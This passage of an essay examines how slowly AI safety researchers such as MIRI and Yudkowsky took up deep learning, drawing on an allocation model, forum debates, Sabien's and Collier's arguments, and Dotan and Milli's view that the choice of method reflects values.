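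This confused a reader, because modern reinforcement learning also uses deep networks. The reply was that people often use "deep learning" informally for everything except reinforcement learning. If the term covers any work with deep networks, much of the research that Hendrycks and Woodside criticised was deep learning. Their complaint is therefore about a second delay, in moving from game-playing agents to language models, and doesn't change the date of 2016 or 2017.

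This second delay was also not limited to safety researchers. OpenAI worked almost entirely on reinforcement learning at first, and many people were very optimistic about it after AlphaGo. The focus on reinforcement learning also looks better now than it did in 2022, because developers have since come to rely on it to turn language models into agents. Hendrycks was criticising a choice he had avoided, since his own doctorate was on deep learning outside reinforcement learning, but he could still be right about the neglect.

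His and Woodside's general argument applies better to the first delay. They thought a community facing so much uncertainty should spread its effort over several approaches, as an investor spreads money, even if each researcher backs only one. A commenter replied that the comparison fails because investors give up some expected return to reduce their risk, whereas safety researchers want to lower the chance of catastrophe as much as possible and might do that best by concentrating on a single approach. The commenter thought the best choice depended on whether each extra person in a small field adds more than the last or less.

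A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose N researchers can work on deep learning or on something else, that deep learning leads to general AI with probability p, and that progress on an approach grows with the square root of the number of people working on it. If x of them work on deep learning, the expected useful progress is

p√x + (1 − p)√(N − x)

which is largest when

x / N = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

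With twelve researchers and a one-third chance (p) that deep learning wins, the best number to assign to it is 2.4. That number falls to 0.7 if p is 20%, or if p is one third but work on networks is half as productive as work on other approaches. So a community of this size had good reason to assign two people to deep learning even if it didn't expect deep learning to win. But if its members thought the chance was one in five or less, or that networks were much harder to make safe, they were roughly right to leave the subject to others.

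The model assumes that the first person on an approach adds the most. If a lone researcher achieves almost nothing, as the commenter thought likely, the case for assigning one or two people is weaker. The best allocation in the model also depends heavily on the forecast. A safety researcher who moved from 20% to 50% after seeing the Atari results should have wanted six of the twelve people to work on deep learning. In 2014, neither MIRI nor FHI had a programme on it.

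### Doubts in 2008 and doubts in 2015

Safety researchers can be excused for being slow to accept deep learning if almost everyone in AI was slow too, but this has to be checked year by year because other people were changing their minds. The excuse holds completely for 2008, when few specialists expected much of neural networks and the best results were on handwritten digits.

A safety group that did no work on deep learning in 2015 was out of step with the leading groups in vision, speech and language, though not yet with those in translation, where statistical systems could still win. Nearly every ImageNet team had used a convolutional network in 2014. By the end of 2015, neural networks had become the most-named algorithm at ACL, and Google had been running deep networks in its phones for more than three years.

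The comparison is different for expectations, because many specialists who used neural networks every day still doubted how far they would go. In 2015 Manning thought their advantage in language might stay modest. In January 2016 Yudkowsky took AlphaGo seriously but wasn't convinced that deep learning would be the decisive method. Even so, he was less sceptical than many deep learning researchers. Bengio, for example, had recently been telling people that the dangers Yudkowsky worried about were a very long way off.

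Yudkowsky kept some of his doubts for a long time. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said he used to tell people that stacking more layers of transformers would not lead all the way to general AI, and that GPT-4 had gone further than he expected the approach to go. When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes. Two years later, three quarters of respondents to the AAAI's survey were still sceptical about scaling, so he was ahead of most of them, though he may have been late compared with Christiano or Legg.

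MIRI had also moved further by 2016 than its agendas alone suggest. In a talk introducing its machine learning agenda, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Jessica Taylor listed the assumptions behind the work. One was that future systems would probably resemble more powerful versions of existing ones and depend heavily on "something like deep learning". This assumption defined a research programme, and her colleagues on the older agenda did not have to share it. Still, the talk suggests that part of MIRI expected deep learning to matter as early as 2016, at the start of the range in the table or slightly before it.

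### A group whose job was to look ahead

Matching the average AI researcher may be too low a standard for safety research. A vision researcher in 2013 could do good work on object recognition without having an opinion about general AI. Safety researchers, however, asked for money and attention by arguing that general AI might be dangerous and that people should prepare for it early, so knowing roughly how it would be built was part of their job. If they did no better than people who had never considered how general AI would be built, they had added little on this question.

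A better comparison might be with others who took general AI seriously. Legg and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010 to build it, and Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 with the same aim. Safety researchers were slower than these two groups in both senses. But this comparison selects people whose companies succeeded. Many others who took general AI seriously in 2012 were backing other methods, and most of them have since been forgotten. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, people from the general AI conferences did not rate neural networks significantly differently from the other experts.

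The forum essay *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* addresses the related question of how far people should trust a pioneer's forecasts. It argues that being first to take an idea seriously doesn't guarantee judging it well, because pioneers may be early out of overconfidence and may become attached to their theories. The essay concedes that its examples of Yudkowsky's mistakes were cherry-picked and that its overall conclusion needed more support.

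A critic of the essay replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed track record. People with clean records have mostly avoided large claims, so judging by errors alone rewards those who say little. The same bias affects comparisons between safety research and AI research as a whole. Yudkowsky's doubts about neural networks are easy to quote because he published them. Thousands of machine learning researchers had the same doubts in 2008 but didn't write them down. A comparison based on published statements will therefore exaggerate the safety community's share of the error.

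The reply is weaker as a defence of how the community spent its effort. We can forgive people for a wrong guess in a new subject and still expect them to notice within a few years that the guess is going badly. Yudkowsky and his colleagues often wrote about the importance of changing one's mind when the evidence changes, so it seems fair to hold them to that.

Safety researchers also had no benchmark to force a decision, which excuses some of the delay. But somebody has to build benchmarks, and when Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues presented ImageNet in 2009, sceptics asked why anyone would attempt thousands of objects when programs couldn't recognise one properly. One LessWrong commenter suggested in 2020 that a safety group could have done something useful by building datasets and public rankings, for example on predicting human preferences. Hendrycks and his colleagues had just released a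 dataset of moral judgements for testing language models. Nobody can know whether a similar dataset would have helped in 2013, when no program could have made sense of the questions.

The commenter was answering another reader, who had imagined a small safety organisation in 2010 that studied scaled-up versions of that year's best AI systems. It might have produced concrete results, attracted talent, and then moved to deep learning with everybody else. It might equally have become a laughingstock by 2015 and damaged the reputation of AI safety. The leading systems of 2010 mostly used hand-designed features and support vector machines, so the organisation would probably have started with the wrong method too. But unlike MIRI's researchers, its researchers would have been running experiments and entering or following contests, and the vision groups in that position took only a year or two to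 switch to deep learning.

### Did the method matter?

Duncan Sabien of MIRI denies that there was an important delay. Replying to the forum writer who had criticised Yudkowsky's change of view, he wrote that the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning was never a crux, and that none of Yudkowsky's wrong guesses about methods "ever mattered to the larger picture". In that picture, a system capable enough to end wars or cure ageing will be very hard to make safe, because far more possible systems are indifferent to human welfare than care about it.

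Sabien compared this to playing chess against Stockfish, a program much stronger than any human. People can easily predict that it will win, even though they can't predict its moves. He thinks a person can likewise be right about the outcome of AI development while being wrong about how it will unfold. He added that deep learning makes the problem worse. Yudkowsky had argued that safety would be hard even for a machine built from parts its makers understood, and developers now train systems they don't understand.

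The forum writer answered that no argument could show that general AI is dangerous regardless of how it works. For example, the danger might be much smaller if deep learning produces something similar to human thinking. Another commenter noted that "hard to make safe" is a weaker claim than MIRI's view that powerful AI would very probably kill everyone, and that the stronger claim has to rest on details of real systems.

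Collier had anticipated the reply that the method doesn't matter, and asked why Yudkowsky and Soares's book would then discuss particular methods so much. One chapter argues that AI systems will have strange goals because developers train them rather than design them by hand. But Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that people would design them. His reason then was that an AI's values would change drastically as it rapidly improved itself. Collier also thinks training may make their goals less strange, since language models pick up human values and ways of thinking from human writing.

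Sabien's position is more consistent than she allows. Someone can believe that carefully designed systems would be dangerous and that trained ones are more so, and then describe whichever kind people are building. But we would also expect the same conclusion to survive a complete change of technology if the evidence had little influence on it, and outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right. Her point about human writing is empirical, and Sabien replied only that the book and its supplementary material already deal with it.

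His defence has a larger gap. He allowed one exception, that some particular design might make reliable alignment possible at all, and this exception matters a great deal to a research organisation. If some methods can be made safe and others can't, knowing which method will win is among the most useful things a safety researcher could know. MIRI acted on this view in 2018, when it announced its search for alternatives to deep learning. Even if the argument that AI is dangerous doesn't depend on the method, the choice of what to work on does. Collier makes a similar point when she writes that small differences in how people expect AI to develop lead to quite different research and policy, and even *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a published rebuttal of her review, agrees that details matter.

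### Refusing an opaque method

Dotan and Milli reject the assumption, needed to measure a lag, that a strong result gives everyone the same reason to switch. They argue that researchers committed to different kinds of model also disagree about what makes a model good, so no contest can settle the matter for all of them. ImageNet rewarded accuracy and put no limit on data or computing power, conditions that suit deep learning. A researcher who cared more about privacy, energy use or working with small datasets could have accepted the result and still seen no reason to change.

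One of Dotan and Milli's examples is close to MIRI's position. Deep networks are often more accurate than decision trees or graphical models, but it is harder to say why they gave a particular answer. Someone who values accuracy most will use a network and perhaps try to make it more transparent afterwards, while someone who considers transparency essential may prefer a model people can already inspect. Dotan and Milli have loans and criminal sentencing in mind more than general AI, but the same reasoning applies to general AI. If a mistake could be fatal for everyone, refusing a method nobody can check is not obviously backward.

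MIRI's 2018 search for alternatives to deep learning is therefore better described as a difference in values, or at least in strategy, than as a delay. Its researchers knew what deep learning could do and chose not to build on it. This description fits the years before 2016 less well, because MIRI's plans from that period don't present its mathematical work as a rejection of deep learning.

People may refuse to use a method because of their values, but that doesn't excuse a wrong forecast about whether others will use it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that opaque methods might become powerful before anyone could make them safe. If he was right to worry about this, he had more reason than most to watch their progress.

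One forum commenter suggested that Yudkowsky might have kept quiet about neural networks if he had seen their potential, to avoid encouraging people to build them, though the commenter didn't claim that he had seen it. Another replied that he could then have published a hash of his prediction, a short code that doesn't reveal the text it was computed from but can later prove that the text existed. Without such a record, a secret forecast can't count in his favour. His public remarks about neural networks also suggest that he didn't expect them to succeed.

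Valuing transparency could also have led safety researchers to deep learning earlier. In 2013 Karen Simonyan and two colleagues at Oxford, whose work Dotan and Milli cite, published a method for finding which pixels in a photograph most affected a network's answer. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus in New York were working on similar questions. A safety researcher worried about opaque networks could have joined this research within about a year of AlexNet, without helping to make networks more powerful or believing that they would lead to general AI. That would have counted as acceptance in use, because it meant studying deep learning. Chris Olah, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", later made such work a major part of safety research.
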